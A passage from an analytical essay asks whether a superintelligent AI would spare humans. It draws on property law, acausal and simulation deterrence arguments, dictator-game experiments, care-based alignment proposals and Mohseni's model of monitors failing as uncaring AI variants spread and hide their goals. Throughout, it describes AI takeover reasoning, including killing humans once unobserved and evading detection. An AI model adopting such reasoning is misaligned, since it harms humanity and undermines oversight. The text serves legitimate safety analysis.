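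Hanson's retirees would be much safer as landowners than as tenants, because people who kept their land wouldn't need to buy any. But not everyone owns land, and owners might sell. Assadi told AXRP that he expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more and invest it. He thinks humans would have no reason to go to war with AIs over this, but he accepts that some AIs might still go to war with humans.

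AIs could also get people's property by outwitting them. A superintelligence could persuade someone to sign a contract that looked generous but ruined them ten years later. Laws against fraud would help only if a judge could recognise the fraud. AIs could also respect every title deed and still treat humans as Jefferson's policy treated tribes. That policy was supposed to work through agreement, but Assadi describes it as a "semi-coerced sale", in which tribes would give up most of their land in return for ploughs, training and recognised borders around what was left. He thinks this was economically rational for the United States, though he doesn't say it was just.

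The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), considers AI systems as subjects, users and makers of law. The arguments above mostly concern AIs as subjects and users. Hanson wants robots to obey the law, and Assadi, like Salib and Goldstein, wants AIs to rely on it for their own business. An AI that made the law could take human property without breaking any rule. The 49 states in Assadi's example could dispossess Alaska by constitutional amendment, and a legislature of AIs could dispossess humans through taxes.

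Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Humans who produced nothing would lose that protection. If AIs imposed a tax that shrank the property of everyone who didn't work by 2% a year, human holdings would halve in about 35 years. AIs that expected to stop working one day would have the same reason as humans to oppose such a tax, unless it applied only to humans.

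## Whether fear of a stronger agent would restrain AI

AIs could safely tax only humans as long as nobody stronger objected. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. But a stronger agent might be able to punish it, and even an AI that had outgrown every rival on Earth couldn't be sure that no such agent existed elsewhere. Several writers think this doubt would give the AI a selfish reason to spare the weak.

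The stronger agent might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets one day and that cares how the AI has treated humans. It might be an agent that reasons like the AI, so that the AI's choice about how to treat humans is evidence of how that agent would treat the AI. Or it might be whoever is running the AI's world as a simulation to see how the AI behaves.

### How much fear would be enough

Let *q* be the probability that such a judge exists and favours sparing humans, *r* the share of the AI's resources that depends on the verdict, and *k* the share it gives up by sparing them. If it spares them, it keeps 1 − *k*. If it doesn't, it can expect 1 − *qr*. So sparing humans pays when

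*qr* > *k*.

If people needed only the sunlight that reaches Earth now, *k* would be about one part in 2.2 billion, even for an AI that never left the solar system. If the judge would decide the fate of a tenth of the AI's resources, a *q* above 1 in 220 million would be enough to restrain it.

But an AI that spared humans might incur most of its losses early, while it is still expanding. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, grants that the fastest way to start might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that a little extra energy at the start could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes, letting it reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate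 that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might claim some of that space first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million.

Sparing people could also lower the AI's chance of winning control. If it lowered that chance by 1%, *k* would be about 0.01. In the table, *r* is still 0.1.

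| Chance of a judge (*q*) | *k* = 1 in 2.2 billion (sunlight) | *k* = 1 in 100 million (a year's delay) | *k* = 1 in 100 (lower chance of winning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Spares humans | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| 1 in 1,000 | Spares humans | Spares humans | Doesn't |
| 1 in a million | Spares humans | Spares humans | Doesn't |
| 1 in 50 million | Spares humans | Doesn't | Doesn't |
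| 1 in a billion | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

A remote chance of being judged by a stronger agent could therefore make an AI spare people after it had won, but not while it was still fighting for control. Matolcsi accepts that his argument wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on a country if that made it more likely to win. He is less worried that sparing people would delay the AI's expansion into space, because a careful AI would want to think for a while before launching probes it might lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

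### Meeting a stronger civilisation

Writers on the discussion forum LessWrong have argued that an AI should treat weaker agents well so that stronger ones will do the same for it. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so another civilisation could have had an enormous head start. An alliance whose members all spare the weak might also grow larger than any other, because it would be open to everyone.

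In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) generalises this idea. The "cosmic host" is any entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as civilisations that span galaxies, the makers of simulations, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. The host might want others to follow its norms even in places it doesn't control. A young superintelligence could have a selfish reason to follow them, because the host might later gain power over it or already control something it cares about.

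The essay offers humans limited comfort. Bostrom mainly advises people on what kind of superintelligence to build, and warns against caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth. He doesn't claim that cosmic norms protect weak species, and he lists "more powerful civilizations have more votes" among the ways the host might settle what those norms are. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs from failed alignment attempts. If such failures usually produced the same goal, that host might prefer the next attempt to fail too, and it would hardly punish an AI for taking over from its makers.

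If some judges would reward an AI for getting rid of humans, their probability must be subtracted from *q*. Suppose the AI thinks there are two chances in a million of a judge who wants humans spared and 1.5 in a million of one who wants the opposite. The difference, 0.5 in a million, is still large enough to outweigh a year's delay. If the two chances are equal, the possibility of such judges gives the AI no reason to spare humans or to get rid of them. We know so little about what aliens would want that we can't say whether the difference is positive, and this is the most serious problem with the argument from alien judges.

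Distance weakens this fear further. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilisation must be at least 100 million light years away, or it would have reached Earth already. The AI would have tens of millions of years to grow before they met, and might be the other civilisation's equal by then. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that some advanced civilisations might be indifferent to what others do, or might shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Even those that cared might be unable to check what had happened deep inside another's territory.

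### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

A different argument applies even if the agents never meet. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. *Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses a game of this kind in which the other player is the agent's twin. If the twins think in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so each will get either 3,000 or 1,000. An agent that reasons like this holds back, although neither twin can affect what the other does. People call such cooperation *superrational*, or *acausal* because it works without cause and effect.

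The two players' choices don't have to match every time. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *m*, holding back is worth 3,000*m* and attacking is worth 1,000*m* + 5,000(1 − *m*), so holding back is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains that a large enough universe might contain distant civilisations whose decisions correlate with one's own, and that the more similar they are, the more reason one has to cooperate with them.

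Suppose an AI doesn't know how it ranks among all agents. If stronger agents use the same reasoning to decide how to treat weaker ones, the AI's decision to spare humans is evidence that stronger agents will spare it. The rule *qr* > *k* applies again, but *q* is now how much the AI's choice raises the chance that a stronger agent will spare it. Humans don't have to give the AI anything in return, so the objection that the weak have nothing to offer fails here.

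The AI safety researcher Nate Soares takes acausal reasoning seriously but argues that it would not save humanity. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, each can get the other to cooperate because both choices depend on the same reasoning. An agent playing against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it should defect, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Soares thinks people are much more like the rock than the twin. If they release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep a bargain, their decision doesn't depend on whether it will.

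A defender could reply that the AI is cooperating with the agents above it and not with humans. If it spared only agents stronger than humans, a still stronger agent could likewise spare only those stronger than the AI. Weaker AIs had the same reason to worry about a rule that excluded the obsolete. But the agents might use a criterion other than strength. They could agree to spare anyone able to work out what the others would do, and the AI might expect to pass that test while humans failed it.

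The reasoning can also fail if an agent knows it is the strongest, because it would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. The second strongest would then expect no mercy and lose its own reason to be merciful, and so on down to the AI with power over humans. This problem doesn't arise if no agent can ever be sure that it is the strongest.

An AI might not accept acausal reasoning. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that recommends cooperating with a twin. In one of its test cases, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. She can see $1,000 in the first, and a reliable predictor has usually put $1 million in the second only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. People who leave it mostly get the million. The paper argues that taking both boxes is still rational, because her choice can't change what is in them and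 taking both is certain to get her $1,000 more. An AI that agreed would see no point in sparing humans to influence an agent it couldn't causally affect. Competition wouldn't necessarily weed out such AIs either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that acausal reasoning can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping the agents who use it to acquire more resources.

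### A test inside a simulation

Matolcsi traces the simulation argument to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. In Matolcsi's version, people somewhere build a superintelligence that is on their side and come to control a large part of the universe. They use a little of it to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI that has just taken over can't tell that its world is simulated.

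An AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on. Matolcsi avoids threatening it with anything worse, partly for moral reasons and partly because a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats.

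An AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If *q* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, sparing them gains more than it loses on average when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

Under this plan too, the people on Earth have nothing to offer the AI, but luckier people elsewhere reward it on their behalf. (Matolcsi admits that his title is misleading, since the plan involves no trick.) The worry that the judges may have different values is also weaker than it was with aliens. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans, but Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans are among the most obvious candidates to simulate Earth at that moment.

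The commenter Wei Dai doubted that anyone today could bind those descendants. He gave the example of a child who swears to spend all his future money on comic books but ignores the promise as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult might keep the promise if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. If the AI thought the simulators had a 50% chance of paying, it would expect five planets instead of ten, and *q* would have to be above 1/6.

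Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could also run vast numbers of simulations in which killing humans went unpunished. Matolcsi answered that it would also have to offer larger rewards than the humans did. Some people would gladly give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up many planets for one.

### Whether the survivors could afford it

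Several commenters thought the number of simulations was irrelevant. If humans succeed with probability *h* and give the AI *B* planets in total, an AI that counts what it gets across all possible worlds will spare Earth when *hB* > 1 − *h*. This requires more than nine planets if *h* is 10%, and about a million if *h* is one in a million. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons this carefully. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and consider only how likely its own world is to be simulated.

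Soares's main objection is that *h* could be far smaller than people's confidence suggests. Someone might give humanity a 50% chance only because she doesn't know how hard alignment is. If it is too hard for us, nearly every world like ours fails. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the universe into branches, and people in the lucky branches would have to give up resources on behalf of those in the unlucky ones. If success took the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion would succeed. Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could barely obtain a single star for the others.

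Matolcsi finds such long odds hard to believe, because ordinary accidents, such as a war that halted chip production, could change the outcome. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split from ours recently. Soares agrees that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if they happened 50 years ago, because they would change who was born. But he argues that people in those branches would have a vast number of other doomed Earths to save, and less attachment to ours. Matolcsi replies that there would also be a vast number of successful branches to save them, so only the ratio of successes to failures matters. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio, but if Soares is right about it, the simulation argument fails.

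### Waiting to find out

Bostrom notes that some of the selfish reasons for obeying cosmic norms depend on a kind of uncertainty that better-informed agents may no longer have. A cautious AI might keep humans alive until it had searched its surroundings, then kill them once it was satisfied that nobody was watching. It would still have to work around them at first, but it wouldn't have to give up any sunlight later.

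This reply is very effective against the argument from alien judges, because the AI faces no penalty for waiting in that argument. The AI could never rule out aliens completely, but it could lower *q* until *qr* fell below *k*. Waiting is less useful if stronger agents reason as the AI does, because an AI that postpones its decision should then expect them to postpone theirs, and to spare it only until they have finished checking.

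Matolcsi designed his test so that an AI must bind itself to leave humans alone while it is still unsure whether its world is simulated. The AI fails if it starts investigating first. It must also be able to bind itself, which he thinks would require solving something like the alignment problem. But the AI may not be unsure, because the real world must contain far more computing power than any simulation inside it. Solving a problem that took enough computing power might therefore show the AI that its world was real. Matolcsi answers that simulators could tamper with the AI's senses and thinking, and that physics outside the simulation might be different. He accepts that some AIs might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators they had never seen.

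### What the AI would have to leave

An AI that wanted to please a judge would do only what the judge asked. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus a deduction proportional to the number of people killed in the takeover. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants accepted. He would still give two planets if the AI left only some humans alive in freedom, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds on a computer. An AI that killed most of humanity would therefore lose at most eight of the basic ten planets.

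He thinks people could ask for much more from an AI that wanted only to survive. If it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, the simulators would guarantee its survival. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it left people free on Earth, and at most 25% if it harmed people needlessly. An AI with an insatiable goal would have far more to lose by giving up power, so the same offer would be unlikely to persuade it.

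Soares thinks a different trade is more likely, in which the AI keeps records of people's brains and sells copies to aliens it meets later. The aliens might buy the copies out of kindness and give them somewhere pleasant to live. The aliens might also have other uses for human minds, and the copies would have no say in how they were used.

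## Protection that comes from care

Matolcsi's simulators would reward an AI for sparing people the simulators had never met, and the aliens who might buy copies of human minds would be acting out of kindness. Both scenarios depend on somebody powerful who already cares about humans. If the AI itself cared about humans, no judge, court or trading partner would have to restrain it. People look after babies and cats that can neither pay nor punish them, which provides some evidence about how far care protects those who can't retaliate.

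### Dividing money with someone who has no say

Economists study this with the *dictator game*. One player receives, say, $10 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has to accept the decision. In the *ultimatum game*, the stranger can refuse the offer, leaving both players with nothing, and so has leverage that the dictator game doesn't provide.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis pooled 616 versions of the dictator game from 131 papers, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Some 36% gave nothing, so the rest gave roughly 44% on average, close to an even split. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) found an average offer of 40% across 75 results from the ultimatum game, in which the second player rejected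 16% of offers. The second player therefore seems to keep about 70% of her share when she loses the power to reject an offer, though different people played the two games.

*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) uses a model by economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike being ahead of others. Let β be how much a dictator, the player who alone decides the split, minds each dollar of her lead. Giving away a dollar makes her a dollar poorer and shrinks her lead by two dollars. If β is above one half, she keeps giving until the shares are equal, and if it is below one half, she gives nothing. Someone close to the threshold could switch from fair to selfish after a small change in circumstances.

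The economist John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, made such a change. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide. In this version 71% of dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the stranger, only 35% gave anything. When they could take up to $5, 10% gave, and the median dictator took $4.50. (Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect from letting dictators take money. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to check published findings, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and did find a substantial one.)

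A superintelligence could take what people already have, so the versions that allow taking are closer to the case of humans and AI. In List's last version, both players had earned their money by spending half an hour preparing a charity's mail. Only 6% of dictators gave anything, but 66% neither gave nor took. People who already own land and savings mostly need an AI to leave them alone, so this result is more encouraging than the low rate of giving suggests. Even so, 28% of dictators took money they knew a stranger had worked for.

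Cochard and Flage pooled 33 studies and found that, in dictator games, people are slightly more generous when they divide a loss than when they divide a gain. One explanation is that people are more reluctant to harm others than to deny them a benefit.

People might also give because they know that experimenters are watching. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how Winking and Mizer tested this at a bus stop in Las Vegas. Someone who claimed to be late for the airport offered people waiting there $20 in casino chips while another stranger stood nearby on the phone. According to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any of the money. But they had little reason to think that a stranger on the phone had a claim to their chips.

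People give a smaller fraction of larger sums. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked over 500 people to promise part of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. People still promised about 20% of a €1,000 prize, around a month's pay for their age group. The number who promised half hardly changed with the size of the prize, but nobody promised everything when the prize was large. A superintelligence would be deciding about far larger stakes than any experiment has tested.

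### Animals

The players in these games were usually much alike, and any dictator could as easily have been the stranger. People and animals differ far more in power. Hume thought that people should treat powerless creatures gently, and many countries now have laws to that effect. These laws typically forbid only unnecessary suffering, and in practice they allow a great deal of suffering that makes food cheaper. In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act protects dogs, cats and monkeys in laboratories, but not animals raised for food or rats and mice bred for research. The federal law on humane slaughter excludes poultry, and most of the roughly 80 billion land animals that people slaughter worldwide each year are chickens.

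In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) observe that people treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry. The difference comes from what people want from the animals rather than from the animals' abilities, since a pig is probably about as clever as a dog. A farmer's customers want cheap meat, whereas a dog's owner wants its company, which she can enjoy only while the dog is alive and reasonably content.

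Few people wish wild apes harm, and many would pay to save them, but loggers and farmers want the land they live on. Mountain gorillas, which rangers guard and tourists pay to see, have increased to more than 1,000. Orangutans have fewer rangers and tourists for the amount of forest they need, and they keep losing that forest to plantations.

People's care protects animals best when it requires little sacrifice or when people want the animals' company. If AI systems felt about humans as people feel about animals, we would do best as pets, but even a well-loved dog has no say in whether it breeds or when its owner puts it down. Most people who buy factory-farmed chicken dislike cruelty, but they never see the farm, and each purchase makes very little difference. AI systems that all had some concern for humans could similarly buy cheap electricity from a power station that had displaced a village.

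### Building care into AI

People are trying to decide what AI systems will want, a chance animals never had with people. Computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes an AI whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which is uncertain what those preferences are. Mohseni quotes Russell's prediction that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

Suppose an AI could drain a marsh to build houses. It thinks there is a 70% chance that people would like the result, which would be worth 10, and a 30% chance that they would hate it, which would be worth −20. If it drains the marsh without asking, the result is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If it asks first and people always answer correctly, it gets 10 when they say yes and 0 when they say no, because it then leaves the marsh alone. That is worth 7 on average, so the AI does better by asking first.

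This works less well if people make mistakes. If they answer correctly with probability *r*, asking is worth 7*r* − 6(1 − *r*), and the AI asks only when *r* is above about 0.54. If the AI first studies people until it is 95% sure that they would like the houses, going ahead is worth 8.5, and asking is better only if people answer correctly more than about 90% of the time. A far more capable AI would presumably be surer of its plans and trust human judgment less, so it would ask less often. It would still be trying to benefit people, but they could no longer count on being able to stop it.

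According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued in August 2025 that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them the way a mother cares for her baby. A baby can't pay or punish anyone, so the comparison suits a permanent capability gap. But most mothers expect their babies to grow up and run their own lives, which humans would never do if the gap were permanent. Mothers also tend to put their own children first, so an AI with maternal feelings for its developer's customers might neglect everyone else.

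Another proposal, inspired by contractualism, is to train AI on principles that people could accept after deliberating on fair terms. The AI might point out conflicts between existing laws and suggest changes, but it would need people's approval before acting on them. This becomes difficult when people disagree. If a majority is enough, 60% of people could teach the AI to exploit the other 40%, but if everyone has to agree, the AI will learn almost nothing. A contractualist would answer that the 40% could reasonably reject being exploited, however the vote went. The AI would then have to judge what is reasonable, and people could check its judgment only while they could follow its reasoning.

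AI companies publish documents about what they train their models to do. In the new constitution it issued for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about the people it deals with and about humanity as a whole. For now, though, Anthropic wants Claude to give even higher priority to not undermining human oversight, in case Claude's training has gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules override developers' instructions, which in turn override users'. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but much weaker evidence of what the models have learned.

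### Would a little care be enough?

Training may well produce an AI that cares about people only slightly. Yudkowsky argued that an AI wouldn't spare people merely because it would lose little by doing so, but an AI that cared slightly about them would also have a motive. In the sunlight example, with κ at 1,000, a weight of about one in a million on human welfare was enough for the AI to spare them.

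But the AI might care about the wrong thing. Mohseni considers an AI that has learned to value some measurable stand-in for human welfare. Let ψ (psi) be the fraction of this stand-in that reflects how people are really doing, and suppose nothing the AI does affects the rest. An AI with alignment α then bargains exactly as if its alignment were

αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α is 0.95 and ψ is 0.5, the effective value of α is about 0.90. With κ = 100 and *s* = 10, people needed an α of at least 0.94 to be as well off as before AI, so this AI would appear to care enough about people but would actually care too little. When α is small, the effective value shrinks almost in proportion to ψ. An α of one in 100,000 would be more than enough in the sunlight example, but if ψ were only 0.05, the effective value would be one in 2 million, and Earth would go dark.

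The formula also relies on the optimistic assumption that the rest of the stand-in is harmless. An AI that cared slightly about "people" might be satisfied with a few thousand contented humans in a reserve, or might prefer to breed humans who were easier to please. Dog lovers have similarly bred pugs to suit their own tastes, though many pugs struggle to breathe. Slight concern would probably protect humans if it were for the people who now exist, living as they choose. But concern that arose by accident in training would be unlikely to take exactly that form.

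### A willing helper that is hard to instruct

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people might be unable to give sensible instructions even to an AI that cared about them fully and would do whatever they asked. He imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. The humans are perfectly willing, but the ants can guide them only with ant concepts, such as food, bridges and predators.

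Conitzer tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear every anteater they see. When the ants begin to die of an infection, the humans don't know what to do, because their duties never led them to study disease. In the second, the ants have given humans more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters. The humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them before they harm the ants. Sometimes they fail. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

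Tighter rules would prevent the farms, but also most of the help. If humans may only give advice, they can tell the ants where a predator is but can't explain a fungus. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a medicine. In another memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred, and humans may do anything that leaves it unchanged. The humans spread across the galaxy to protect one species on one planet. The ants never leave Earth, though they might have wanted to if someone had slightly redesigned the ant hill.

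The seventh memoir resembles Russell's proposal. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature. The council might settle for giving ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

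Unlike the ants, humans can give instructions about things they don't understand. A patient can tell a surgeon to do whatever will save her leg, but to stop if the operation becomes likely to kill her. People could likewise tell an AI to leave them their land and to change nothing about them without their consent. Conitzer's problem therefore seems worse for people who want an AI to give them a wonderful future than for people who mainly want it to leave them in peace. The second group still faces the problem, though. The fungus killed ants that nobody had harmed, and people can hardly give meaningful consent to something they cannot grasp.

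Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have a different kind of AI in mind. A system might be only somewhat cleverer than people, so people could still judge its plans with effort and help. It might be dangerous because of its speed or engineering skill while understanding less than people do in other ways. He thinks existing alignment approaches could be valuable for such systems. But he sees no reason to be confident that people can understand everything important, and notes that they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

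Conitzer suggests that aligning an AI that is to humans as humans are to ants may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. One of those problems is whether there are moral facts. If there are, people might feel safer leaving decisions to a superintelligence that could discover them, but he points out that the facts might not favour humans.

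### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf and colleagues at IBM propose judging a superintelligent AI by how it treats weaker agents. They call this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd protects a flock but also culls it. The AI has to look after weaker agents, control them, use them for its own purposes and morally justify what it does.

As an example, Bouneffouf and colleagues describe a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The main robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. Observers would watch whether it frees the cleaner when the cleaner gets stuck and whether it keeps the pet away from the charger, and would ask it to explain its behavior. The researchers present this as a concept and report no experiments.

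Their formal version scores an AI from 0 to 1 on how much it uses weaker agents, how much it controls them, how much care it gives without direct benefit to itself, and how much priority it puts on its own survival. It does not score the moral justification. To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, but only moderately on care. Suppose the minimum is 0.7 for each of those three and 0.3 for care. A robot that scores 0.9 on use, control and survival and 0.4 on care would pass, while one that scores 1 on care but 0.1 on use would fail.

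Passing the test would therefore show that an AI treats weaker agents much as people treat animals, which offers little reassurance to humans who would be the weaker agents. Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect an AI that passes to avoid domesticating humans, but this is hard to reconcile with a criterion that requires so much control. The household experiment could still be useful if observers simply recorded how often the robot helped the others when helping reduced its own reward. They would learn something about its care, at least while it held power over toys.

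### Why care might not last

Developers copy AI systems, modify them and retire them, so there will be many variants, and some will care about people more than others. Mohseni's Proposition 7 concerns which variants spread. He assumes that each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A caring variant leaves humans a share *x*ₐ, and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect an uncaring variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. For every unit of resources, the caring variant keeps 1 − *x*ₐ, while the uncaring one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average. Uncaring variants therefore spread exactly when

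σ*q* < *x*ₐ.

Suppose caring reduces what a variant keeps by *x*ₐ = 0.1, and being caught not caring reduces it by σ = 0.25. If monitors at first detect 80% of uncaring variants, the expected sanction is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Uncaring variants then keep 0.8 and caring ones keep 0.9, so the uncaring ones die out.

But the monitors may be AIs from the same population, and Mohseni assumes that uncaring ones detect nobody. If a share *z* of the population is uncaring, detection falls to 0.8(1 − *z*). Caring and uncaring variants keep the same amount when 0.25 × 0.8(1 − *z*) = 0.1, which gives *z* = 0.5. If 40% of the population is uncaring, the uncaring variants keep 0.88 and decline. If 60% is uncaring, they keep 0.92 and take over.

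The table shows this tipping point for other values, with σ still at 0.25.

| Initial detection | Caring variants leave humans 5% | They leave 10% | They leave 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% uncaring | 50% uncaring | 25% uncaring |
| 60% | 67% uncaring | 33% uncaring | Uncaring variants always spread |
| 40% | 50% uncaring | Uncaring variants always spread | Uncaring variants always spread |

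The more generous the caring variants are, the more easily uncaring ones displace them. Monitors from outside the population would remove the tipping point, because the detection rate would stay at 80% no matter how many AIs stopped caring. The rate might still fall as AI systems became better at hiding what they want.

Mohseni also simulated a population in which 80% of the AIs began with an alignment of 0.99 or higher. As the AIs grew more capable, monitors found it harder to catch the uncaring ones. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its level before AI three quarters of the way along the path he had chosen. When selection was fast, this happened after 29% of the path. (These figures depend on his choice of values.)

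Selection can also work against humans when every AI cares about them to some degree. If one AI supports humans, all the others that care about them benefit too, so each would rather leave the support to another. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The most caring AIs therefore provide all the support while the rest reinvest, and the givers' share of total resources shrinks. If even one AI with resources falls short of the alignment that a single ruler would need, the human share eventually falls to a level that leaves people no better off than before AI.

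These results assume that generosity slows an AI's growth, but a caring AI could keep up with its rivals by reinvesting everything now and giving later. People would get nothing in the meantime, and monitors would find it hard to tell this AI from one that never intended to give.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in 2025 that natural selection is a poor model for AI because developers deliberately choose which systems to keep. They see the process as more like domestication, in which breeders kept the tamest animals. Mohseni's formula allows for this by counting a developer's decision to retire a model as a sanction. A developer who deletes every uncaring variant she finds sets σ at 1. Then, if caring variants leave humans 10%, outside monitors need to detect only slightly more than 10% of the uncaring ones to stop them from spreading.

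That makes deliberate selection a strong protection for as long as humans do the selecting. It favours care only if developers want care and can recognise it. Otherwise, they would also keep an uncaring model that sold well and behaved well when observed. Breeders could select tame animals because they controlled which ones reproduced. Developers now have similar control over AI systems, but they would lose it if AI systems came to design their own successors. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to build successors that also cared about them, but it would need a reliable way to tell whether it had succeeded.

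## Whether humans would keep equal moral standing

An AI that cared about people, and built successors that did too, would still have to decide how to weigh human interests against those of other minds. It might try to answer correctly and conclude that humans come second. The lodger whose landlord owned the court was owed heat but could not claim it. Under this AI, people might not be owed the heat at all if another mind needed it more. That could happen if other minds had higher moral status than people, or if they had the same status but gained far more from the same resources.

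### A status above persons

The debate about higher moral status began with human enhancement, when philosophers asked whether drugs, genetic changes or brain implants could turn some people into beings who count for more than everyone else. Allen Buchanan doubted it in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). In his terms, a being has *moral standing* if it counts morally in its own right, and its *moral status* is how much it counts compared with others. On the Kantian account he discusses, a person is a being that can act on reasons and take part in holding itself and others accountable. Buchanan thinks of this capacity as a threshold, so people who reason brilliantly have the same status as people who reason badly: "what matters is whether one has the capacity in question". If he is right, a superintelligence would at most be a very gifted person, with the same moral status as a human.

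The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be another threshold further up. A language school can put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Likewise, all the people we have ever met might fall within one band of moral status, so their equality doesn't tell us whether there is a higher one. Agar calls the beings who would be in that higher band *post-persons*.

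Persons are supposed to be inviolable already, so it is hard to see what a higher status could add. Agar answers with an argument from Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to stop a meltdown from destroying a town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this saves at least 10,000 others. A being whom it would be wrong to kill even to save a million people would then have a higher status than a person. But the existence of such a being wouldn't by itself lower the threshold of 10,000 for killing a human.

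Buchanan also objected that nobody has described what the higher threshold would be. Agar thinks we should expect this, because if post-persons owe their status to a kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could do some of it and would then be a post-person too. He suggests that we defer to cleverer minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. He expects those minds to find a higher status because we already know of three levels (rocks have no status, sheep have some and persons have more) and because there is unlimited room for reasoning better than ours.

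Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the steps between them involve new kinds of capacity. Sheep, unlike rocks, can suffer, and people, unlike sheep, can justify what they do to one another. Reasoning much better than a human may not be a new kind of capacity. Deferring to a superintelligence about moral status is also riskier than deferring to mathematicians about decimals, because the superintelligence would benefit from its own verdict. Agar would defer only to sincere minds, but a sincere judge can still be biased, and humans would be unable to check its reasoning. Humans are biased too, and our dislike of having a lower status is no evidence that we wouldn't have one. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* argues instead that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ours because they would be less vulnerable.

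### What a higher status would permit

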